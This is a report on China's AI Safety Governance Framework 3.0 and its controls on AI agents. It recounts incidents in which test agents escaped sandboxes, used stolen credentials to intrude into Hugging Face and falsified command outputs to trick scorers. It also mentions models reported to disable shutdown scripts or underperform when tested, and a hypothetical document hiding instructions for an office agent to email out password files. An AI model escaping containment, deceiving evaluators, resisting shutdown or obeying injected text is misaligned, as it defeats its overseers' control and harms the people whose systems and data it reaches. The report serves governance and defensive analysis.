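# Controls on AI agents in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

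## What the framework is and who issued it

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a Chinese guidance document that categorizes the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. The standards body TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) published it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It is the third version in three years and the first with a separate risk category for AI agents. It also has a nine-page appendix on agents. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

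### Agents, chatbots and two kinds of sandbox

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, using tools, memory and access to other software. A chatbot only produces text, which has no further effect unless a person acts on it. If someone asks a chatbot how to free up space on a hard disk, it will list some commands, which the person can check before running. An agent given the same job may run the commands itself, and a mistake could delete files before anyone notices.

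Formal definitions of an agent tend to be broad. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which 杨 (2024) quotes in a talk on agent security, *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, covers any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. Chinese safety guidance is about something more specific. For example, an industry guide to assistant agents, described by 曹 and 向 (2026) in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, divides an agent's work into a loop of seven steps: input, perception, decision, memory, tools, execution and collaboration. An agent takes in an instruction, reads the state of the files or the screen, picks a next step, draws on what it has stored, calls a program, carries out the action and perhaps passes part of the job to another agent. Each step needs its own protection, because an attacker who cannot change the instruction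 may still be able to corrupt the memory or the tool.

*自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) reports from a computing conference that Ren Kui, a security researcher at Zhejiang University, sees three simultaneous changes in AI agents. They have gone from exchanging text to operating on an environment, from producing one output to pursuing long tasks, and from replying within a session to running on their own.

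TC260 uses "sandbox" in two unrelated senses. In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a program from reaching anything outside it; 李 compares it to a locked room. TC260 uses this sense when it mentions weak "sandbox isolation" in a box on autonomous cyberattacks. The "sandbox" supervision it recommends in the framework's first principle, and again in a section on governance, refers to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator lets new technology operate under limited risk, with room to make mistakes and correct them. Such a trial need not involve an isolated environment.

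Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the same conference about a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside an isolated sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. 李 treats this as an agent breaking through isolation. On the facts given, the agent seems more likely never to have worked inside the sandbox. That failure needs a different remedy, because a sandbox gives no protection if the agent can also work outside it.

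### Who wrote it, and what standing it has

TC260 released the framework at the opening ceremony of China's annual Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, Shandong province. According to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the CAC's WeChat account, the committee organised specialist bodies, research institutes and companies to draft it. The notice lists only two of them by name, the China Academy of Cyberspace and the CAC's data and technology centre.

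TC260 formally belongs to China's national standards administration. However, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes it as an organisation under the CAC, which it calls China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which is loose but not absurd, since the CAC guided the work and the cover carries the name of TC260, a committee close to it.

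Companies also took part. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, alongside research laboratories and universities. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, describes the drafting of version 1.0 as a search for consensus that would make the framework practical and acceptable to industry. The recommendations are therefore probably ones that much of the industry thought it could accept.

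Two of the experts in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, work for the two drafting bodies that the CAC's notice singles out. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace praised the approach. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's own data and technology centre was fairly frank about the gaps, saying that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

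The framework is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick for judging companies, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer described version 2.0 in similar terms, comparing it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. They also thought version 2.0 could be a preview of technical standards, and possibly regulations. Those standards or regulations may give the guidance practical force.

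### The parts of the document

AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 keeps what it calls the core logic of the earlier versions: classify the risks, address them with technical measures, then add governance measures around those. The Chinese text is 48 pages long, and an English translation follows in the same file.

| Part | Subject | Starts on page (Chinese text) |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | Why a new version | 1 |
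| Section 1 | Five principles of governance | 2 |
| Section 2 | Classification of risks | 3 |
| Section 3 | Technical countermeasures | 14 |
| Section 4 | Governance measures | 20 |
| Section 5 | Safety guidelines | 25 |
| Appendix 1 | Principles for grading risks | 34 |
| Appendix 2 | Risk management for agents | 37 |
| Appendix 3 | Principles for trustworthy AI | 46 |

Section 2 divides risks into three groups. Inherent risks are defects in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks come from using AI, including misuse and malicious use. Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment and ethics, and TC260 includes a possible escape from human control in this group. The English contents page calls this group both "secondary" and "derivative", but the Chinese word is the same. Section 3 gives technical countermeasures for each group.

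The framework covers agent risks in several categories. Agents come first among the application risks, under four headings: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool calling, and memory. TC260 dealt with models that exceed their authority under inherent risks, and with agents that launch cyberattacks on their own under a separate heading on network security.

Section 4 deals more with institutions than with engineering, and includes the regulatory sandbox. Section 5 arranges its guidelines by stage of a system's life cycle, addressing in turn those who develop models and algorithms, those who build and deploy applications, those who run them, and those who use them. This arrangement dates from 2025. Version 1.0 arranged its guidelines by type of party, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European office that follows Chinese standards,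 explains the switch as an attempt to leave fewer gaps. According to 央视新闻's summary of version 3.0, government is responsible for rules, standards and monitoring, while companies must build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement.

Appendix 2 is the part most relevant to agents. It takes up nine pages, compared with six for all the technical countermeasures in section 3, which suggests that the appendix was a priority.

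### Loss of control in versions 1.0 to 3.0

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese word, 失控, has a looser meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature, but identified two dimensions in ordinary usage: a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. One can occur without the other. The agent that wiped the student's computer was out of control in the first sense because it disobeyed, but nothing in the story suggests that anyone would have had trouble switching it off. Over three versions, the framework's treatment of loss of control has widened from people losing control of AI to include agents that misbehave.

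TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. None of its four principles is about control. The last risk it lists, in the ethical category, is that AI might become uncontrollable "in the future". This includes the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The framework also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, listing it with degraded performance and interruptions as a fault that improper use or an outside attack can cause.

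Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The drafters kept the scenario and sharpened it, writing that they could not rule out sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI would similarly try to seize resources and power (quoted in Jiang, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, 2025). The passage still described a future danger. More important, the drafters added a fifth principle, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Jiang cites Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who read the principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing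 risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang was writing for the CAC's own website, where some enthusiasm is to be expected, but the changes were substantive. Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI with loss of control at the top and a call for humans to keep the final say at critical stages.

The fifth principle (1.5) keeps its title in version 3.0 but now opens with agents. TC260 calls for stronger prevention and governance of "prominent risks" such as agents' behaviour going out of control. It wants international consensus on governing these risks and trustworthy use of AI worldwide. It proposes a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to maintain a safety baseline and prevent abuse. The principle ends by saying that AI must always remain under human control, which closely matches Xi Jinping's words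 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai two months earlier, as quoted in The Straits Times. The principle states aims but sets no thresholds or deadlines and assigns no duties to any particular party.

The change of subject still matters because engineers can look for, log and block an agent that exceeds its permissions, while a struggle with a self-aware machine is hard to test for. Agents have also already exceeded their permissions. Two weeks after the release, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) that risks people used to discuss mainly through scenarios now have real cases to investigate. He was talking about discussions at the United Nations, where a main topic was an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another company's systems in July.

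TC260 is still concerned about catastrophic AI risks. The first principle in version 1.0 covered threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding list in version 3.0 also includes human survival and development. The introduction to the principles now calls for shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, which the 2024 introduction did not.

The preface gives the reasons for revising the framework. It says that over the past year models have become better at planning long tasks, holding long contexts in memory and reasoning through complex problems, while agents have become better at calling tools and working across applications. It adds that products such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents have brought these abilities from a few professional settings to the general public. It describes the change as a move from "answering questions"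 to "executing tasks", and connects it with more automated, larger-scale cyberattacks and with online risks that spread into the physical world.

The shift to agents seems to have begun before late 2025, the date Wen gave in an interview with CCTV News (央视新闻). That date would explain why agents dominate the 2026 version and not the one before, but Geopolitechs was already listing the evolution of large models into agents among the reasons for version 2.0. The scale of use does seem new, as does the drafters' readiness to treat agents as a subject in their own right.

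In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that a better system helps to build a still better one, so each round may come faster than the last. Describing this as already happening is a strong claim for an official body. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them, and in the preface it asks only for attention and vigilance on this question.

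## Agent behaviours the framework warns of, and the incidents behind them

An AI agent can do harm by breaking rules on its own while pursuing an authorised task, or because an outsider has tampered with what it reads, remembers or uses. TC260 covers both in section 2 of the framework, sometimes in the same sentence, although developers need different controls for each. The best-documented incidents of summer 2026 involved no outside attacker.

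### Breaking rules to finish a task

TC260 lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" (2.1.1(d)) among the inherent risks, alongside false outputs and unreliable safety mechanisms, which makes it a defect of the model rather than a form of misuse. According to the clause, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections to complete a task or reach a goal. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The 2024 version described an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power. The only motive in this clause is completing the task, so it covers a model that breaks the rules because it cannot finish a job within them.

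Box 1, directly below the clause, gives examples from what TC260 calls industry reports, without naming any model, company or study. Some models were told to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others, trying to raise their scores, broke out of isolation through flaws or configuration defects in the test environment and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 attributes shutdown refusal and concealment to "individual" models, so it is not claiming that models generally behave this way.

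TC260 expects such behaviour to weaken safety constraints, let systems evade human intervention and lead to abuse of permissions. It also thinks the behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and the validity of safety tests.

TC260 treats taking resources without permission and evading intervention as model defects, but it lists AI escaping human control among the derivative risks, with AI's effects on society. Those two behaviours would make up much of such an escape. Treating them as defects has a practical advantage, because a regulator can ask a developer to fix a defect, while no one in particular is responsible for an effect on society.

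The neighbouring clause, 2.1.1(c), covers injection attacks, in which an outsider gets a model past its guardrails by hiding a malicious instruction in material the model reads or by altering its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The visible result may be the same forbidden action as when a model strays by itself, which the other clause covers. A filter that looks for hostile instructions can help against an injection attack, but when a model strays by itself there is no such instruction to detect.

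### Identity, planning, tools and memory

Section 2.2.1 is the new category for agents. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News (央视新闻) that agents and embodied AI, such as robots, now have separate entries because what an agent does in virtual space can spill over into the physical world. The category's four short clauses each mix ordinary faults with attacks. The table sorts these risks by whether they require bad intent.

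| Agent risk | Can happen without an attacker | Usually the work of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions (a) | Giving the agent too much access | Hijacked credentials, impersonation |
| Reasoning and planning (b) | Misread intentions, straying from the path | Hijacked goals |
| Tool calling (c) | Overloaded resources | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated responses |
| Memory (d) | Improper retention, distorted memories | Contaminated or stolen memories |

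An agent's memory can cause problems with or without an attack, and the two cases may need different controls. For example, an agent that books travel might keep a customer's passport number for years after the trip. The remedy is a rule about what to store and when to delete it. If someone instead plants a false note in the agent's memory saying that a hotel has changed its bank account, that rule may not help, and the developer needs a way to check where each memory came from.

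An agent that can delete every file on a computer when its task concerns one folder has too much access, even if its identity is beyond doubt. Stronger authentication may keep out a thief who tries to impersonate the agent, but it does not reduce the agent's access. Narrower permissions limit the damage that either the agent or an impersonator can do.

TC260 names three causes of planning errors: limits in the agent's design, changes in its environment and malicious interference from outside. Only the third involves an attacker. At the computing conference 李 covered, Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the Chinese fintech company Ant Group, said that agents are clever but also childish and very easily misled. He was thinking mainly of attackers, who can use an agent's knowledge base, databases and tools as stepping stones. But he also described a problem that exists even without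 attackers. Agents work mostly in natural language, which is ambiguous, so it is hard to define exactly where their limits lie.

A developer who reads only the four clauses in the agent category will miss some of what can go wrong with an agent's parts. Under data security, TC260 mentions the poisoning of agents' memory again (2.1.3(d)), and under computing facilities it mentions flaws in the skills and plug-ins that agents call (2.1.4(b)).

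### Attacks that nobody ordered

Clause 2.2.3(c) concerns an agent that has a legitimate task and starts a cyberattack to complete it. TC260 writes that the agent breaks the rules, forms its own intention to attack, carries out the attack and breaches security boundaries. In serious cases, it says, this could cause a large-scale security incident without warning.

Box 2 explains how a reasoning error can become an attack. Agents can now reach networks, run programs and handle files, so faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations if the model's behavioural constraints, sandbox isolation and real-time monitoring are all too weak. TC260 adds that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks by themselves, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

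These are different kinds of evidence. A model that completes a simulated attack on request has shown that it can attack, but this is little evidence of whether it would do so unasked. Breaking out of a test environment without instructions is evidence of what a model tends to do. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines ability. The paper, by a team from Fudan University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI, among others, treats autonomous penetration as a core ability behind harmful autonomous cyberattacks. It notes that many international statements on AI safety regard such attacks as a red line.

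Clause 2.2.3(a) covers human attackers who use AI. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线* (2026) describes a 12-wave campaign in early July in which attackers used a system built on open-source agents, with up to eight sub-agents at a time. They broke into government websites and email, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. Because the agents did what their operators wanted, giving the operators a stop button would not have protected the victims, who had to rely on their own defences or on the model's refusal to help. Under 2.2.3(c), the operator is innocent and presumably wants the attack to end, so permissions, monitoring and a stop button on the operator's side can work.

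### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. In its first statement, OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident".

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company switched off the classifiers that stop dangerous cyber activity in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were impossible,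 which the test's designers had not intended.

From 8 July, agents got past these limits, reached the internet and exchanged messages on an improvised board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

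According to the technical report, between 10 and 13 July agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

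The investigators differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test. Most already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the effort was pointless even as a way to pass.

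The case closely fits clause 2.1.1(d), as it involved unauthorised permissions, outside resources and safeguards that failed. It also fits 2.2.3(c), except that the assigned task was itself a hacking exercise. The last example in Box 1, of models that break isolation to improve test scores and intrude into real systems, closely matches the case. OpenAI had disclosed its role on 21 July, eight weeks before TC260 published the framework. That the example refers to this case is still an inference, and Anthropic's models had also intruded into several companies' systems during tests. A Chinese public warning, translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, is more explicit and names both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

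One exchange on the board is hard to classify as either a fault or an attack. An agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. TC260 would probably call that a hijacked goal, but the go-ahead came from another of OpenAI's own agents, acting without malice. Checks designed to keep outsiders out may not stop a trusted agent from passing on a bad instruction. Some agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join, so a few well-behaved runs do not prove much about a model.

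OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities as one would after an outside attack, but had not addressed the models' tendency to look for another way round, which needed changes in training and monitoring. Its security alerts caught the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

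The independent investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers did not set out to check OpenAI's own report, so the company is the only source for the server count and most of the timeline.

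### Kimi K3 and the British test sandbox

On 6 August the American research firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had broken out of a sandbox from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli yapay zeka modeli "Kimi K3", İngiltere hükümetinin test ortamından kaçmayı başardı* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the model reached the internet through a configuration error and found the solution to its problem on the code-sharing site GitHub. It gained no unauthorised access to anyone else's website or service.

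Anadolu Ajansı also says the British government institute ran the test, but this seems to be wrong. According to Сизов (2026), *Китайський штучний інтелект Кімі пройшов кібертестування*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story, the private firm Frontier Security ran it independently, and the sandbox that Kimi K3 escaped from was the firm's copy of software that the institute makes freely available.

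The model did not need exceptional hacking skill to escape. A joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) had found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, attributed the escape to a gap in the test environment and not to a complex vulnerability. The firm's researchers warned that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably do the same (The Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*). In a statement on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI reported a comparable problem in its work with Irregular, an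 outside testing partner, where a misconfigured environment had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet.

TC260 mentions "configuration defects" in Box 1, so the drafters may have had cases like these in mind. Kimi K3 fits only half of their example, because it left its isolated environment but did not intrude into a real system. The incident is better evidence of careless containment, and of a model's readiness to look up an answer, than of aggression.

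Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so clause 2.1.1(b) is also relevant. In it, TC260 warns that others may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. Singer complained that the public version of Kimi K3 lacked cyber safeguards. But fewer restrictions can also help defenders. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used another open Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

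### Deception and refusal to shut down

The Hugging Face transcripts are the most detailed evidence on deception. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint investigation, reports that agents deliberately falsified the recorded output of some commands in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the dataset. The falsifications were small trials that a reader could easily spot. Agents also tried to alter earlier records, but the investigators saw no case where they succeeded in altering the original transcripts.

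The agents usually targeted the automated scorer. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and one of the worst cases he found was a malicious code contribution with a misleading description. A United Nations scientific panel put it more strongly in its first brief on 21 September, which 央视新闻 summarises as describing agents that deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating. The two accounts are compatible if "evaluators" includes software, though that may not reassure a company that relies on automated scoring.

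In July the British institute published research in which every model it tested would at times cheat to achieve an objective, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Reuters, drawing on research documents and experts, reported in late September that agents powered by Chinese models had learned to deceive, get round restrictions and conceal failure (published in The Star as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, 2026). An earlier technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), found that reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) and unsafe reuse of tools persisted at "non-negligible levels" in agents that change their behaviour over time.

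None of this shows models hiding their abilities, the other form of deception in Box 1. The agents in the ExploitGym test did roughly the opposite by trying to look more successful than they were.

The evidence for shutdown refusal is even thinner. Box 1 describes models that tampered with a shutdown script but gives no test design or rate. Red Hot Cyber's *Towards AGI* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has considered scenarios in which an AI ignores people's attempts to stop it, but these are not test results. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and its account mentions no resistance from the agents. One agent complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause, but this was a coordination failure between agents, not defiance of a human order. TC260 still has good reason to include shutdown refusal because of what it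 would mean if it became common.

### Cases that came to light later

Other incidents became public around or after the framework's release on 14 September. In the most serious, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian public health website in June, according to 胡 (2026) in *防范AI网络攻击，规则与技术要“两手抓”*, a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials called it the first known case of an agent breaking into a government website. 胡 counts more than 20 reported cases worldwide in 2026 of AI getting out of control and attacking other people's systems, mostly company websites.

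| Case | Became public | Relation to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Box 1 describes it closely, without names |
| Kimi K3 in a test sandbox | 6 August | Box 1 describes it in part, without names |
| Australian health website | September | Probably too late for the drafters |
| Deceptive Chinese agents | Late September | After publication |
| Tsinghua student's wiped computer | October | After publication |

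Later cases support the drafters' choices. TC260 had cautioned in section 2.2.3(c) about attacks that come without warning, and the Australian intrusion went unnoticed for about two months.

The reports on Chinese agents also bear on a question raised by Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk that American developers were debating. Thorbecke (2026) quotes him in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and counters with a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-authored by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Kimi K3 is also a counterexample, because it left its sandbox despite being well behind its American rivals.

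### From tests to ordinary use

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and the Hugging Face test was an extreme one. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, set hacking tasks that were sometimes impossible, and let agents reason at great length. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Even under these conditions, the 700 agents that attacked were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, although they were more than half of those that used the message board.

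OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Giving the model ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, had it been running on the test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

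That is a large effect and a good reason not to treat the attack as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do. But OpenAI measured it itself, on only one kind of task, and a hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents when use is heavy. For example, if an agent without safeguards went badly wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a hundredfold reduction would make that once in a million, which is still ten incidents a day at ten million tasks a day.

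Agents also caused trouble on tasks that did not involve hacking. On 8 May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet with links to files it could not open. It tried to compromise an internal service to get online, and failed. A few days later another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, and left a note asking other agents to supply it. These tasks are much closer than hacking to what people ask of agents at work, where missing files and broken links are common. The Tsinghua student's agent also caused damage on an everyday computer, though that is one professor's anecdote and the task involved a software vulnerability.

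It is less clear how well instructions protect ordinary users. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that explicit safety reminders and constraints in the prompt gave "only superficial protection" against agents' behaviour drifting by itself as they work. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction may not contradict this, because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure rather than drift, and it changed the surrounding software as well as the prompt. A prompt may discourage an obvious break-in but still fail to prevent gradual drift.

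Whether safeguards are present also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI can put its own prompt, monitors and filters around ChatGPT, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3 decides which of these to add, if any. A test with few safeguards may therefore be a fairly realistic picture of ordinary use for someone running a downloaded copy. TC260 ties the danger in Box 2 to weak behavioural constraints, weak isolation and weak monitoring, all of which can differ between two copies of the same model.

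## Limits on what an agent can reach and do

Two copies of the same model can run in very different surroundings, so much of the prevention falls to whoever builds those surroundings. In clause 2.1.1(b), TC260 complains that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, under opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. With open models, anyone can remove the mechanisms. In both cases, a company that deploys an agent has good reason to add its own limits that still hold when the model misbehaves.

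These limits differ from some of the framework's older measures. One countermeasure in version 2.0, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), was to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. That restricts the model's knowledge but does little to prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder, a mistake that requires no special knowledge.

虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, describes version 3.0 as covering agents from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool calls, memory and output to retirement. The framework's principles and risk clauses state aims for these stages but set no measurable limits. For example, TC260 lists excessive authorisation as a risk without defining how much is excessive. Under principle 1.2, measures should match the risk, which depends on where people use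 a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

Engineers and commentators recommend the controls in the table against the risks TC260 names. A developer could use them to meet the framework's aims, but their wording does not come from Appendix 2. The last column is likewise a judgement about who is best placed to implement each control.

| Control | What it checks | When it acts | Risk it answers | Who can build it |
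|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and for whom does it act? | At sign-in and at each request | Hijacked credentials, impersonation | Deployer, identity provider |
| Permissions | Does this task need this access? | Before the task, then at each request | Excessive authorisation | Deployer |
| Planning limits | Does this step belong to the task? | Before and between steps | Straying from the path, hijacked goals | Model developer and deployer |
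| Tool checks | Is the tool sound, and is this use of it acceptable? | At installation and at each call | Hijacked or poisoned tools | Tool maker, deployer |
| Memory protection | Where did this note come from, and who may read it? | When the agent stores or recalls a note | Contaminated or stolen memories | Deployer |
| Isolation | Can the program reach anything outside? | While the program runs | Errors or attacks that turn into real operations | Deployer, or the tester during tests |
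| Human approval | Does a person accept this action? | Just before the action | Unauthorised sensitive operations | Deployer |

### An office agent meets a hostile document

A hypothetical example shows how the controls work together. An employee has an office agent with access to email, company files and a command line (a text window for running programs). She asks it to sort 2,000 files on a shared drive into folders and remove duplicates. One file is a price list from outside the company. It contains an instruction in tiny white letters for any AI assistant to collect all files with passwords in them, email them to an outside address and then delete the price list.

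TC260 covers this attack twice, as an injection attack (2.1.1(c)) and as data poisoning (2.1.3(d)), which includes tampering with the document library that a deployed model uses. The employee has done nothing wrong, and neither has the agent so far, because it has to open files to sort them.

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to ignore commands it finds in documents and to ask before doing anything dangerous. *【Day 4】Agent 能使用工具，不代表它應該擁有所有權限* (hardness1020, 2026), a tutorial on a Taiwanese site for programmers, describes such instructions as useful but not a security boundary. The model may misjudge which files are important, lose track of the rule in a long session, or obey the text the rule was meant to guard against. The tutorial recommends enforcing important rules in program code outside the model, where text hidden in a document can't change them.

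### Identity and credentials

Yu Rui, a researcher at the First Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, told a computing conference that agents need digital identities that others can recognise, verify and trace. Part of his reasoning was that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the responsibility has to end with the person, organisation or platform behind it. The identity would therefore need to name that party as well as the agent.

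Some of the infrastructure already exists. In September the Chinese internet registry CNNIC launched ATI, a platform that gives agents verifiable identities. According to 虎嗅网, ATI reuses the internet's domain name system and the certificates that browsers use to check websites. ATI can confirm that a request comes from a particular agent, but it can't confirm that the agent should be allowed to make a payment.

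The office agent should therefore sign in under its own account, marked as acting for the employee. If it used her password, the records would show her emailing the files. But a separate account doesn't stop the attack. When the agent follows the instructions in the price list, it still passes every identity check, because it is the company's agent using its real credentials.

Identity controls are more effective against theft. A thief who copies a credential that expires within the hour has little time to use it. 虎嗅网 also suggests refusing any request in which the agent's identity and the credential's identity don't match. An inspector could test this by presenting a mismatched pair. The rule would be relevant to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. But this is true only if the platform under attack can tell who is presenting a credential,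 and many systems accept anyone who holds a valid one.

### Permissions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. It helps to distinguish an agent's capabilities from its permissions. As hardness1020 points out, the same file-reading tool can open a public document or a private encryption key, so controlling only which tools an agent has is very crude. The system also needs to control what each tool may access.

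A 虎嗅网 commentary gives an example of a precise permission for an agent that books a flight. The permission names the user, the agent and the task, sets a budget of 5,000 yuan, allows payment but not signing contracts, and expires on Friday. The agent can pass the job down at most two levels, and the user can revoke the permission at any time. The commentary compares permissions to a lease and says they should end when the task is done, though the agent's identity can last for years. The Implementation Opinions, a government policy document on agents from May 2026, also call for agents to stay within what the user has authorised.

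A similar permission might let the office agent read and move files in one shared folder until six o'clock, without access to email. The agent then couldn't email the passwords, but it might still be able to send them from the command line. On a computer with an open internet connection, a one-line command can upload a file without using the email program. Removing the email tool therefore gives little protection if the deployer leaves the command line unrestricted.

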